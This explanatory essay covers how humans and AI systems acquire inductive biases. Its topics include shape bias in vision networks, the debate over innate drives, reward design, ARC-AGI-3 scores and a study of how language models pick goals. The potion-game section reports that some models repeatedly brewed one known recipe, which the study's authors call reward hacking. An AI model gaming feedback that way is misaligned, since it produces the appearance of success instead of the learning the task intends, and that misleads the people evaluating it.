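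*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes a middle position, using an analogy with evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to swim fast, but also because both inherited a backbone. Squid hunt in the same water without one and look quite different. Likewise, learners might converge on a concept only if they share certain design features as well as a world. In a reply, a defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis argues that the important pressures, to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently, are nearly universal. The defender concedes that if learners had to share more than that, the hypothesis would lose the strength that makes it interesting.

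### Texture and shape

Image classifiers can predict well without making the choices a person would. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested them on pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People nearly always classified the pictures by shape. Standard networks such as ResNet-50 classified them by texture on 70% to 80% of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). In ordinary photographs, cats have both the shape and the fur of cats, so training on such pictures did little to make the networks rely on shape over texture.

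The usual score is

shape bias = *N*_shape / (*N*_shape + *N*_texture)

where the two numbers count answers that match the picture's shape and answers that match its texture.

Later networks came much closer to people. Geirhos and colleagues raised the score by repainting the training pictures in random artistic styles, which made texture a poor guide. Larger networks and more training data also helped. Google's ViT-22B, a network with 22 billion adjustable settings, scored 87% in 2023, compared with about 96% for people. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes another method, which changes the training pictures over time to imitate how children's eyesight develops.

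But a higher score doesn't always mean a network has become better at recognising shapes. *Visual Anagrams* reports that removing the texture from the backgrounds of the test pictures raised ordinary networks' scores about as much as retraining on repainted pictures had. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) found that the texture in some test pictures still contains the outline of the object it came from, so an answer counted as texture may depend on shape. The formula also ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. A network that gave nine shape answers, one texture answer and 90 wrong answers would score 90%.

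Even a perfect score would not show that a network has a toddler's shape bias, because these networks choose among categories they have already learned rather than extending a new name to new things, as toddlers do.

### What the learner brings

**Architecture.** A standard classifier can recognise an apple, then confidently label the same picture a toaster after a change people barely notice. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes work by Fort and colleagues, who gave classifiers each picture at several resolutions at once and required consistent answers. To make these classifiers mistake a cloud for a mountain, the researchers had to add a dark outline and turn the white areas into snow, changes that also make the picture look more like a mountain to a person. The training pictures still came from the internet, but the new design led to a more humanlike concept.

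**Training objective.** CLIP is a vision network that learns by matching pictures with captions. Huh and colleagues found that its representations resembled those of language models more than other vision networks' representations did. The similarity decreased after further training to sort pictures into fixed categories.

A learner with only touch could discover that a ball is round but not that it is red. Some differences between the senses are easier to overcome. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that children born blind who later gain sight can quickly learn to recognise by eye the shapes they know by touch.

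The psychologist James Gibson proposed that what an animal perceives depends on what it can do. A child soon learns that a mug has a handle to hold. A robot that lifts things by suction would have more use for smooth, flat surfaces, so it might group the mug with a tile instead of a jug.

**Memory.** A complete physical description of an apple would take about 10²⁵ numbers, but a few, such as its position and momentum, are usually enough to predict how it will move. A learner with little memory has to find a summary like this, while one with more memory can store separate cases, as Kosoy and colleagues suspected their agents had done with the blicket machine.

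**Lifespan.** The marble learner benefited from knowing that bags are uniform because it drew so few marbles from each. After drawing 1,000 marbles from a new bag, 990 of them black, it would put the chance of the next one being black at 99.0% if it expected uniform bags (*a* = 0.1) and 98.5% if it expected mixed ones (*a* = 10), so knowing about bags in general would hardly matter. A child doesn't have time to learn about every object from that many examples. An agent that trains on billions of images may be able to, and then it has less need for the general expectations that help people learn quickly.

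These examples don't show how large each effect would be in a machine that explored a whole home. More experience might make some of these effects disappear, as it seems to for children who gain sight. But a bigger memory and a longer life might make a machine less humanlike even as its predictions improved.

### Should a machine resemble the people who teach it?

Hansen argues that both an agent's environment and its abilities should match ours. He criticises a proposed training environment that would send an agent all its input as a single stream of bits. Human vision has a two-dimensional structure from the start, but an agent that received a picture through this stream would have to work out that the picture had two dimensions before it could learn much from it.

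His other argument is that an agent similar enough to its teacher can guess what the teacher would want in a new situation by asking what it would want itself. It has to guess because it usually sees the teacher only during lessons, which reveal little about what the teacher would want elsewhere. A machine with very different expectations would often guess wrong.

The experiments by Hill and colleagues support part of this, since a first-person view improved generalisation. But networks have also learned from video to expect objects to persist, without a body or a teacher, so some everyday biases don't require a close match. A machine could also come to understand a teacher unlike itself by watching many people in different situations. Hansen offers arguments and examples rather than an experiment, and he claims only that "some minimal commitment to naturalism is necessary", which is easier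 to accept than the idea that a machine needs a human body.

Any account of general intelligence has to say which goals and environments count as simple, because no agent can do well at all of them. In *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2009) proposes that something is simple if it is easy to communicate within a community of agents with bodies, and calls this the embodied communication prior. By this standard, "ceramic things break" is simple because one person can show another by dropping a mug. A rule about thousands of separate pixels might be just as accurate, but would be hard to demonstrate or put into words.

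This fits Smith and colleagues' finding that toddlers learned the shape bias when an adult named the objects but not when they only played with them. It fits less well with newly hatched chicks, which see a partly hidden moving object as whole without instruction.

The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and had no need to explain its moves. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes how researchers found chess concepts in it that were new to grandmasters, then taught the grandmasters those concepts. A concept can therefore be teachable even if it did not develop through communication. But the researchers had looked specifically for teachable concepts, so their success doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's other concepts people could learn. A stronger test of Goertzel's idea would give two groups of identical agents the same experience, require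 the agents in only one group to explain things to each other, and compare how the two groups generalise.

### Having a concept and choosing it first

Some of the agents that Hill and colleagues trained could recognise shapes but lacked the human preference for them. A learner's concepts determine which hypotheses it can consider, and its biases determine which of those it favours. Two learners could both understand "red" and "ceramic" and still make opposite guesses about the red plastic cup. Evidence that machines share our concepts therefore does not show that they share our biases.

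Even the evidence about concepts is mixed. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that language models organise concepts in humanlike ways. But *The Grounding Gap* (2026) found that, for abstract concepts, models relied more than people on verbal associations and less on emotions and other inner states. In one comparison of how strongly each concept was linked to different kinds of experience, the best model's correlation with people was about 0.38, out of an estimated maximum of 0.97. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people, so machines can become more alike without becoming more humanlike.

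The difference in ranking is clearer in puzzles where the solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compared the rules that people and AI models gave. People used the intended concepts considerably more often, while the models' rules often referred to individual cells, rows or columns instead of objects. Some models found the intended rule but applied it incorrectly, so a wrong answer did not always mean that a model lacked the concept. Models could also reach a right answer through an unintended rule that happened to work. Newer models may solve many more of these puzzles, but it would be impossible to tell from a higher score alone whether they try the same rules first as people do.

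Teachers may be able to influence which of two concepts a machine prefers by choosing suitable examples, as Hill and colleagues did with shape words. But the machine must have both concepts first. A machine with no concept of a person's goal would have to acquire one before it could prefer "she wants the bear" to "her arm moves left".

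## Is one general drive enough, or are many specific ones needed?

A machine might learn about people's goals by watching them, but only if it spends time doing so. The formulas for curiosity and empowerment have no term for people or any other particular thing. Jacob Cannell and Steven Byrnes, who both study how brainlike AI might work, disagree about whether such general drives would be enough. Their argument, much of it in blog posts and comments, is about innate drives, the parts of a reward function that are fixed before learning starts. Cannell thinks a few general drives account for most of what infants learn. Byrnes thinks evolution added many specific ones, and suspects a machine would need at least one of those too.

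### Cannell's case for general drives

Evolution favours animals that reproduce, but reproduction comes far too late in life to guide what a baby learns. Cannell, in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, estimates that it comes about 100 billion of the brain's basic time steps after birth, and thinks no brain could plan that far ahead. A baby can instead pursue something that helps with almost any later goal, and Cannell proposes empowerment, or control over what happens next. He borrows examples from the 2005 paper that introduced the measure: sugar gives a bacterium time to reach more places, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more options.

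In simple simulated worlds, agents rewarded for something close to empowerment have learned to walk, run and hop, open doors, use keys and escape predators. Cannell acknowledges that researchers often gave these agents a correct model of their world. An agent without such a model can't tell which actions give it control, so it must first learn how its own body works and then explore. He therefore treats curiosity as a step towards empowerment.

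Speech is one example of how this might work in a child. Babies hear people talk for much of the day, so a brain that learns to predict sounds will learn a lot about speech. A baby who seeks control will then discover that some movements of her mouth and throat make similar sounds, and will practise them. Cannell explains status-seeking in the same way. What a toddler's parents think and feel affects nearly everything that happens to her. A general drive for control applies to her father's mood as well as the position of her arm, so she learns to influence both.

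Hunger, thirst and pain matter too, but they mostly fade once the need is met, so Cannell doubts that they could train a whole brain. He makes exceptions for sex and altruism, which empowerment alone can't explain. He is also unsure which general drive fits people best. In the Atari and Minecraft data he cites, the variety of what players saw matched human play best, followed by information gain and then empowerment, though empowerment may have come last because of how the researchers approximated it.

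### Byrnes's learning and steering systems

Byrnes uses "learning system" to mean the parts of the brain that he thinks start blank. These include the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and make up more than 90% of the brain's volume. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs reflexes and supplies the rewards that train the learning system. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* traces all human desires, even compassion and justice, directly or indirectly to those rewards. Squirrels and people have broadly similar learning systems, but Byrnes thinks squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to win friends because their steering systems reward different things.

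The steering system needs its own senses. Mice run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird of prey. Genes can connect that response to the superior colliculus, a small visual area that detects crude patterns without learning them, but not to the visual cortex, where nothing determines in advance which neurons will learn to respond to birds.

The steering system is too crude to represent a joke or a colleague's respect, yet people find both rewarding. In Asterisk, neuroscience researcher Adam Marblestone explains how Byrnes accounts for this. Parts of the learning system, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict what the steering system is about to do. For example, a baby laughs when circuits in the hypothalamus detect mild signs of danger, such as tickling, and no sign of serious trouble. A Thought Assessor receives signals from many neurons and strengthens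 its connections to those that help it predict the laugh. As the child learns more about the world, those neurons come to represent subtler mixtures of danger and safety, until a joke can trigger the same response as tickling. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of these predictors, for many different innate reactions.

### Why curiosity might need direction

Byrnes agrees that a machine would probably need curiosity early in its training. A knowledgeable AI might seek new information because it helps it design a better solar cell, but a machine that knows nothing hasn't yet learned that information is useful. He worries that curiosity has no direction. A curious machine might spend forever finding finer patterns in the shapes of clouds, or in a computer program called Rule 110.

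Rule 110 updates a row of cells, each of which is on or off. A cell will be on at the next step unless it and its two neighbours are all on, all off, or all off except the left-hand neighbour. This rule is the whole program, but it produces very complicated patterns.

Whether a machine would get stuck on them depends on its reward. An ideal learner seeking information gain would lose interest once it knew the rule and the starting row, because they determine everything that follows. A real network can't work out all the consequences, so it could keep improving its predictions and earning a reward for learning progress. Cannell thinks empowerment avoids this problem because watching a fixed program gives no control. But a machine that could choose the starting row would have plenty of control. Cannell acknowledges a similar problem with a command that repeats whatever an agent types, which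 gives the agent almost complete control over what it observes. He proposes measuring control over the state of the world instead. But Belikov's robot, which fills a notebook with random symbols, would still earn its reward because the notebook is part of the world.

Byrnes has a hunch that a machine would therefore need a second drive, to pay attention to people, speech and perhaps technology, though it might need this drive only at first. The drive could matter a great deal for learning everyday biases. The toddlers in Smith and colleagues' experiments learned to extend names by shape only when an adult named the toys. A machine that spent its time watching clouds would hear no names and would never see what people reach for. Cannell answers that a child's surroundings are already full of speech and of people whose behaviour affects her, so a general drive would lead her to them anyway.

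### Faces, bats and landscapes

There is some evidence that the human brainstem contains a face detector from birth, although it detects only three dark blobs in a rough triangle. Byrnes takes this as a sign that evolution directs infants' attention to people, and suspects there is something similar for speech. Cannell accepts that the detector exists and helps the cortex get started, but thinks it only speeds up learning that would happen without it. The detector's existence doesn't show which of them is right, because evolution could have favoured it just for saving time.

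A crude built-in cue could make learning much faster. Marblestone describes a 2012 computer model by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman that starts with a detector for one thing setting another in motion. The mover is usually a hand, so the model gets examples of hands without anyone labelling them. If it also has an innate face detector, it can learn to judge where people are looking by assuming that they tend to look towards their hands, which would be a useful start on understanding goals. However, the cues in this model act as labels rather than rewards, so it supports the case for some built-in help but doesn't show that the help must be a drive.

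Byrnes's favourite example is flapping. He says newborn bats flap their wings constantly while newborn humans don't flap their arms, even though flapping is useless to both at that age. He concludes that bats have an innate drive to flap and that human babies have drives to grasp, stand and walk. Cannell thinks a single drive for control would make a bat flap its long wings and a baby flail its short arms, because their bodies are built for different movements. He allows that bats might also start with some wiring for flapping. Byrnes admitted that he hadn't checked whether bats raised alone flap as much, and neither cited a measurement of how much control flapping gives a newborn bat.

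Byrnes and Cannell also disagree about whether an infant could work out what is empowering. Byrnes gives the example of deciding in the morning whether to pocket a set of lock picks, which might give someone more options in a city but would just be extra weight on a remote mountain. Someone who doesn't know where she will be that afternoon can't tell whether to take them, and a newborn knows far less about her future. Cannell replies that the infant's estimate only has to reflect what she knows so far. For a newborn, that means learning to control her limbs, head and voice.

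This is a good answer for skills whose effects a baby notices at once. It is less convincing for play-fighting, which young animals do even if they have never seen a real fight. Cannell says that a cat pinned by a dog has few options, so it learns to avoid being pinned. That explains how the cat plays once a fight has begun, but Byrnes asks why it starts one instead of staying on the couch. For a general drive to explain this, something in the play itself, such as surprise, would have to be rewarding, because the benefit in later fights is too distant for a kitten to foresee.

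Byrnes and Cannell's argument about landscapes was the least productive. Surveys have found that young children from different countries prefer pictures of savanna with trees, and that adults in many countries like paintings with water, plants and animals. Byrnes thinks evolution is probably responsible, because an animal in the wrong habitat may die before it can learn from its mistake. He doubts that the superior colliculus could recognise a tree, so the innate preference would have to be for some simple visual pattern. Cannell thinks people like such views because they offer information. A river, for example, changes with the light and weather, and suggests places to explore. Byrnes objects that someone who has had the same view for three years learns almost nothing from it. Neither theory predicts which pictures people will hang on their walls, and the worldwide popularity of landscape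 calendars could also explain the surveys.

Byrnes has since developed his account of status in *Reward Function Design*, which proposes an innate "Approval Reward" that people receive when friends or idols think well of them and, more weakly, when they just imagine it. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans might feel a little pride in wearing them at home alone. That seems odd if people seek status only for the influence it brings, since imagined approval brings none. But a habit that began with real approval could carry over to imagined approval, as long as the person kept receiving real approval too.

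### How much they agree on

Byrnes suggested that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a computer program), and Cannell said that sounded reasonable. Both think that the cortex is a general learner, that curiosity is innate, and that sexual attraction and altruism depend on innate circuits. They also roughly agree on how such circuits work. Cannell suggests that a crude innate detector for human shapes tends to fire together with the cortex's learned concept of a person, and that this correlation lets the brain connect the two.

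The two positions are even closer for a machine that only has to learn well. Byrnes guesses that the simplest reward for a powerful AGI would have two parts, curiosity and attention to people. Most of the thousands of lines would affect what a person cares about, such as food, friends and avoiding spiders. They might still affect learning indirectly, since a child who fears heights and enjoys company will have different experiences from one who doesn't. A machine with only one or two drives could therefore learn very efficiently but learn somewhat different things from a child.

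### The brain's neglected training signals

Marblestone thinks researchers have put too little effort into finding out what the brain rewards. He divides modern AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and argues that engineers have largely mastered the first two. Since 2016 he has proposed that evolution built many specific training signals for different parts of the cortex. He cites several findings in favour of a complicated steering system:

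- In 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem.
- Catherine Dulac's laboratory identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact afterwards.
- Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the region where the fly learns associations.

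The large number of cell types doesn't imply a large number of drives, because the same regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones. The circuits for isolation are more direct evidence for specific drives, since they motivate mice to do a particular thing.

Song learning in birds is the best example of a specific drive that guides learning. A young bird memorises an older bird's song, then sings thousands of attempts at it. Its dopamine neurons respond according to whether each note is closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, so it performs the song it has learned instead of correcting it. A general drive for novelty or control would give the bird no particular reason to copy the older bird. But part of this reward is learned, because the bird has to hear the song before it can compare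 its own attempts with it.

Marblestone warns that the details of Byrnes's theory are far from confirmed, and that testing it might take years of large brain-mapping projects. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning might spend a few paragraphs on what to reward and the rest on how to maximise the reward. Yet if engineers reversed the reward for a program that learns to win at Othello, it would learn to lose instead, which takes quite different skills.

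He also points out that a person can learn to drive in about a week, while self-driving cars have taken 15 years and $5 billion. Several readers objected that the person has years of everyday experience and drives on roads designed for people. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that human rewards are better.

### Why evolution might reward something other than fitness

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested whether an agent does best when its reward is simply the result that matters. They defined an optimal reward as

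*r*_opt = the *r* that maximises E[*F*(*h*)]

Here *h* is the whole life of an agent that learns from reward *r*, *F* is the fitness that life achieves, and E is the average over the environments the agent might be placed in. The agent learns only from *r* and never observes *F*, much as an animal seeks sweet food without knowing about reproductive success.

In the first experiment, agents lived in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Each agent gained a point of fitness for every step it wasn't hungry, and eating satisfied it for one step. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each giving a number to every combination of hunger and thirst, and let agents learn for 75,000 steps.

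Agents rewarded only for being fed did very poorly. Even with an added penalty for hunger, they did worse than agents with many of the rewards that took account of thirst. All of these better rewards penalised thirst. The best gave a hungry agent −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't. When the penalty for thirst was much larger, agents spent so much time drinking that they ate too little.

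The second experiment produced something like play. Food was inside two boxes, and an agent had to open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did then could raise its fitness. The researchers searched 54,000 rewards, and the best one penalized agents less for opening a box than for leaving both closed. Agents with this reward practised opening boxes before there was anything to eat. When food appeared, they already knew how to open the boxes, while agents rewarded only according to fitness still had to learn.

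These results explain how evolution could build in a drive to explore, but they don't favour Cannell's general drives over Byrnes's specific ones. The successful reward was very specific, since it was for opening boxes. Boxes always contained food, but their locations varied from one life to the next, so the agents still had to learn where they were. However, the researchers considered only rewards based on hunger and the state of the boxes, so their search could not have found a general reward for information gain.

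The best reward also depends on the learner. An agent that already understood its world perfectly and could plan its whole life would need no reward except fitness. Singh and colleagues used a simple learning method that explored by occasionally acting at random, and rewards beyond fitness made up for its weaknesses. A machine that learns and plans better than an animal might therefore need fewer specific drives than evolution gave the animal.

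### Is any simple reward enough?

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make the bolder proposal that a simple reward in a rich enough world could produce most or all of the abilities associated with intelligence. For example, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to recognise dirty utensils, remember where things go and persuade children to make less mess. Even a reward of one point for each round pebble could lead an agent to study tides, invent tools and set up a company to collect more. Satinder Singh also co-wrote the paper about evolved rewards.

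If Silver and colleagues are right, a machine might not need any exploration drive. The pebble collector would explore whenever that helped it find pebbles. But they don't promise that it would learn quickly, and they say its speed will depend on the environment, the learning method and the agent's inductive biases. They also allow for some innate knowledge, such as a newborn gazelle's response to a lion. In a footnote, they add that an agent's internal reward may differ from its designers' goal, so designers who want pebbles could build an agent that is also rewarded for curiosity.

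Existing agents suggest that a reward for reaching the main goal might not be enough without a separate reward for novelty. In the Atari game Venture, agents trained only on the score never earned a point, while those that also had a novelty reward did well. The real world is much richer than an Atari game, but that would not necessarily help an agent without a novelty reward, since it might have to search even longer before finding its first reward.

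The data scientist Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calls the thesis almost meaninglessly vague and says its supporters offer no specific evidence beyond repeating that intelligent behaviour is consistent with it. The objection is serious because, for almost any behaviour, someone can invent a reward that the behaviour would maximise. Silver and colleagues say they are making the stronger claim that intelligence will emerge from rewards nobody chose for that purpose. Researchers could test this, but so far the main successes have been in much narrower settings, such as AlphaZero learning board games from wins and losses.

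Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that reward maximisation fails to explain several things, including knowledge, language and imitation. He compares the thesis to radical behaviourism, which explained behaviour by its history of rewards. Silver and colleagues anticipate this comparison and reply that their agents can build and use internal states. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to representing every aim with one number. One number can combine several aims, as it did for the agents that had to balance food and water, but somebody has to find the right balance. Rajagopal (2023), in *What’s Next if Reward is Enough?*, points out that someone who accepts the thesis still has to decide what the reward should be, and looks to animal learning for ideas.

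Even if a simple reward could produce general intelligence, that intelligence might not learn as people do. Silver and colleagues expect different rewards and environments to produce different forms of intelligence. An agent that had spent its life collecting round pebbles might understand objects very well and still guess that a new word refers to whichever object is round.

### Observations that would favour each side

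Researchers could test Byrnes's example by raising young bats away from adults and giving them a device, such as a pedal that moves a light, that provides more control over their surroundings than flapping does. If the bats practised with the pedal and flapped less, that would favour a general drive for control, whereas if they flapped just as much, that would favour a specific drive.

Researchers could test whether an agent needs a specific drive to attend to people by using a simulated home with talking residents, like the one for comparing active and passive learners, and adding a window with drifting clouds and a screen running Rule 110. Two otherwise identical agents would explore the home, both rewarded for information gain and empowerment. One would also get a small reward for looking at face-like patterns and listening to speech-like sounds. If Cannell is right, the agent without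 this extra reward would soon take an interest in the residents anyway, and would eventually do as well as the other on tests of names and goals. If Byrnes is right, it might stay with the clouds or the screen and fall behind. The researchers could also make the residents talk less, to find out how far a general drive depends on people being hard to ignore.

Researchers could also repeat Singh and colleagues' search with both general and specific rewards available. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a suitable kind of simulation, in which agents inherit their parents' rewards and breed or die depending on their age and energy. Cannell's position would look stronger if the agents that flourished in many different worlds relied mostly on information gain or empowerment. Byrnes's position would look stronger if rewards for particular things, such as opening boxes,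 kept evolving even though general ones were available. Repeating the experiment with better learners would show whether the specific rewards were still useful or had only made up for poor learning.

A third agent in the same simulated home, rewarded only for collecting round objects, could test Silver and colleagues' thesis. If it learned what to expect of objects, words and people about as quickly as the other two agents, the choice of drive would matter less than either Cannell or Byrnes believes.

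## Can a system trained on human text get there without exploring?

Language models learn from the written record of people's exploration. If that record contains the everyday biases, a machine might acquire them by training on it, and the drives its designers built in would then matter much less.

### The case for a shortcut

A language model spends most of its early training predicting the next word in human writing, and training adjusts it to minimise its average surprisal. Suppose a sentence begins "The red plastic cup rolled off the counter and". A model that associates red things with breaking will give too much probability to "shattered". Over many such sentences, it will do worse than a model that associates plastic things with bouncing, so training favours the guess a person would make.

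Text also contains information that silent video lacks and that a curious machine alone in a house would not find. "I flipped the switch and the light came on" records an experiment, including who did what. Stories state people's goals outright, and writers use nouns the way other people do.

But people seldom write down what every reader already knows. A recipe doesn't mention that the eggs will stay in the bowl. Dubova (2022) argued in *Building Human-Like Communicative Intelligence* that models trained only on text often lacked common sense for this kind of reason, and that machines would need bodies, active exploration and responsive teachers. In one of her examples, a dining table was too wide for a doorway, and the language model GPT-3 suggested cutting the door in half with a table saw. GPT-3 is now several generations old, and its mistakes were a poor guide to what later models could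 do.

### High ability without a childhood

According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the longstanding cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture says that if a network stays connected when any single link is removed, some collection of loops in it uses every link exactly twice. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude later that year proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also reports solutions to two open problems in black hole physics.

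None of these models explored a home as a child does, so a machine can become extremely capable without a childlike drive to explore. Developers train models on text, but also by trial and error, rewarding right answers in subjects where a program can check them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that this trial-and-error training works only in subjects a model already knows a lot about, whereas people can reason well about things they know little about.

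Ability and humanlike learning are separate questions. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, solved the cycle double cover conjecture but at first scored poorly on puzzle games that most people can learn in minutes.

### Unfamiliar games

The games come from ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and in later levels the player has to combine what they have learned. The designers checked that a program pressing keys at random could not beat the later levels even in a million steps.

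The test is especially relevant here because its designers tried to restrict it to core knowledge, such as that objects persist and collide, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. It has no letters, numbers or familiar pictures such as keys, so a player has to rely on the general expectations that mattered most in the experiments by Dubey and colleagues.

The score depends on efficiency as well as success. According to *Schema* (2026), the test compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number taken by people playing for the first time, and penalizes extra actions quadratically. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets about a quarter of the credit for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets about 1%.

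At the launch, ARC Prize (2026) put people at 100% and the leading AI systems at 0.26%. The figure for people means that they could solve every game, not necessarily that any one person solved them all. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, also stayed below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By the end of the year the scores looked very different:

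| Model | When reported | Standard software | Software that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models at launch | March 2026 | 0.26% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The two columns differ in what the model can remember. The standard software lets the model carry forward notes it saves. The other software also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses the history when it grows too long. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with these added memory settings.

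*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes Astra's near-perfect score to the surrounding software, but that software only preserved what the model had worked out itself. A person who forgot most of their reasoning after every move would do badly too.

Some high scores may reflect familiarity with the games. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) warns that a model may have seen the 25 public games in training, so near-perfect results on them don't show how well it would do on the others. Astra's scores are better evidence because they come from a set that ARC Prize does not release to the public.

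### Good guesses, or a lot of thinking?

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning its moves. The curious agent that Dubey and colleagues tested started with no knowledge and needed more than a thousand times as many inputs as adults. The games were different, but the contrast is still the best evidence that training on human text, followed by further training, can supply much of what such an agent lacks.

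Counting a player's actions gives evidence about its biases that a final score doesn't. In a new game, many rules fit the first few moves equally well, and a player who tries the wrong ones first wastes actions. If Astra wastes fewer actions than most people, it must be ranking the possible rules well.

It might not rank them as people do, though. The test counts only actions that affect the game, so a model can consider any number of rules between moves and pick the action that eliminates the most. A person who tries "that block is chasing me" first and a model that works through hundreds of rules about individual cells could need the same number of moves. Earlier models often explained similar grid puzzles with rules about cells. Asking Astra and human players to predict what happens next after the same few moves would show whether they generalise alike. Cases where both are wrong would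 be particularly informative.

A model that has practised on enough similar puzzles can also do well without the biases, or expectations, that let a person solve the first one. In a check described in *ARC-AGI-3*, Gemini 3 Deep Think received puzzles from an earlier version of the test as grids of digits. Nobody had told it which digit stood for which colour, but in its reasoning it correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta. The ARC Prize Foundation takes this as a sign that the model had seen a lot of data from the test.

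The agents that play these games do explore, and at least one does so with no drive to explore. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. It guesses at the rules, tests each guess with a short burst of actions, and records in its files which guesses it has confirmed or ruled out. It has no learned exploration policy, and its network does not change while it plays. It explores because it can't win otherwise, much like the pebble collector that Silver and colleagues imagined. Such an agent might behave very differently if there were nothing to win.

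### What models choose when nobody sets a goal

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. On each turn, the player chose one of six potions to attempt, picked ingredients in order, and found out whether the recipe was right. A random guess had a 1 in 12 chance of being right for potions with two ingredients and a 1 in 24 chance for those with four. The recipes for some potions contained clues to others.

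Players first practised each potion twice, then had 144 turns to attempt whatever they liked. Afterwards, they took a surprise test on all six potions, plus two new ones whose recipes they could infer from the others. They got no extra money or course credit for learning recipes.

The researchers ran a text version 50 times with each of five models. Four were general-purpose models from 2025, and the fifth, Centaur, was further trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate people.

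| Player | Right while choosing freely | Right in the surprise test | Repeated the previous potion | Variety of potions chosen (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.3 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 2.0 |

The last column is the entropy of the player's choices, which would be 2.6 bits for someone who attempted all six potions equally often. People came close to that. They gradually learned the recipes and then tended to rehearse them in cycles. GPT-5 usually found one recipe, nearly always an easy one, and kept brewing it. Its median test score was 17%, which is what a player would get by knowing one of the six potions.

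Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking, because the models exploited a known solution to get positive feedback. It could also be a reasonable response to an unclear task. Nobody had told the models that the point was to learn, and a player who only wants to succeed has no reason to stop brewing a potion that works. The people weren't told either, but they may have guessed that the researchers wanted them to try everything, or they may have been curious. Claude's behaviour is harder to defend, because in every run it chose the first potion on the list most often, and it usually failed to make it.

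A language model can spread its efforts much as people do, as Gemini did, but Gemini explored in a different way. Many people worked through the possible recipes in the order the ingredients appeared on the screen, which meant they didn't have to remember every failure. They did this about 13 times on average, compared with fewer than 4 for Gemini. The models also varied less from run to run than people did, and every model was further from its closest human match than people typically were from theirs.

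The researchers tried several ways to close the gap. When they asked GPT-5 to reason step by step, its success while choosing freely rose to 99%, but its test score reached only 32%. Telling models to act like human participants made little difference. When acrobatic moves replaced the potions, Claude got 45% right instead of 7%, though it still repeated the same goal almost every time. The overall pattern held when invented words replaced the potions and ingredients, and when GPT-5.4 played the original version on a screen.

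Newer models might choose differently, and the main experiment ran GPT-5 at its minimum reasoning setting. Still, a model can be very good at exploring for a purpose and show little inclination to explore without one. The agents on the simulated island did explore without a task, but their instructions described them as curious.

### Sampling or curiosity?

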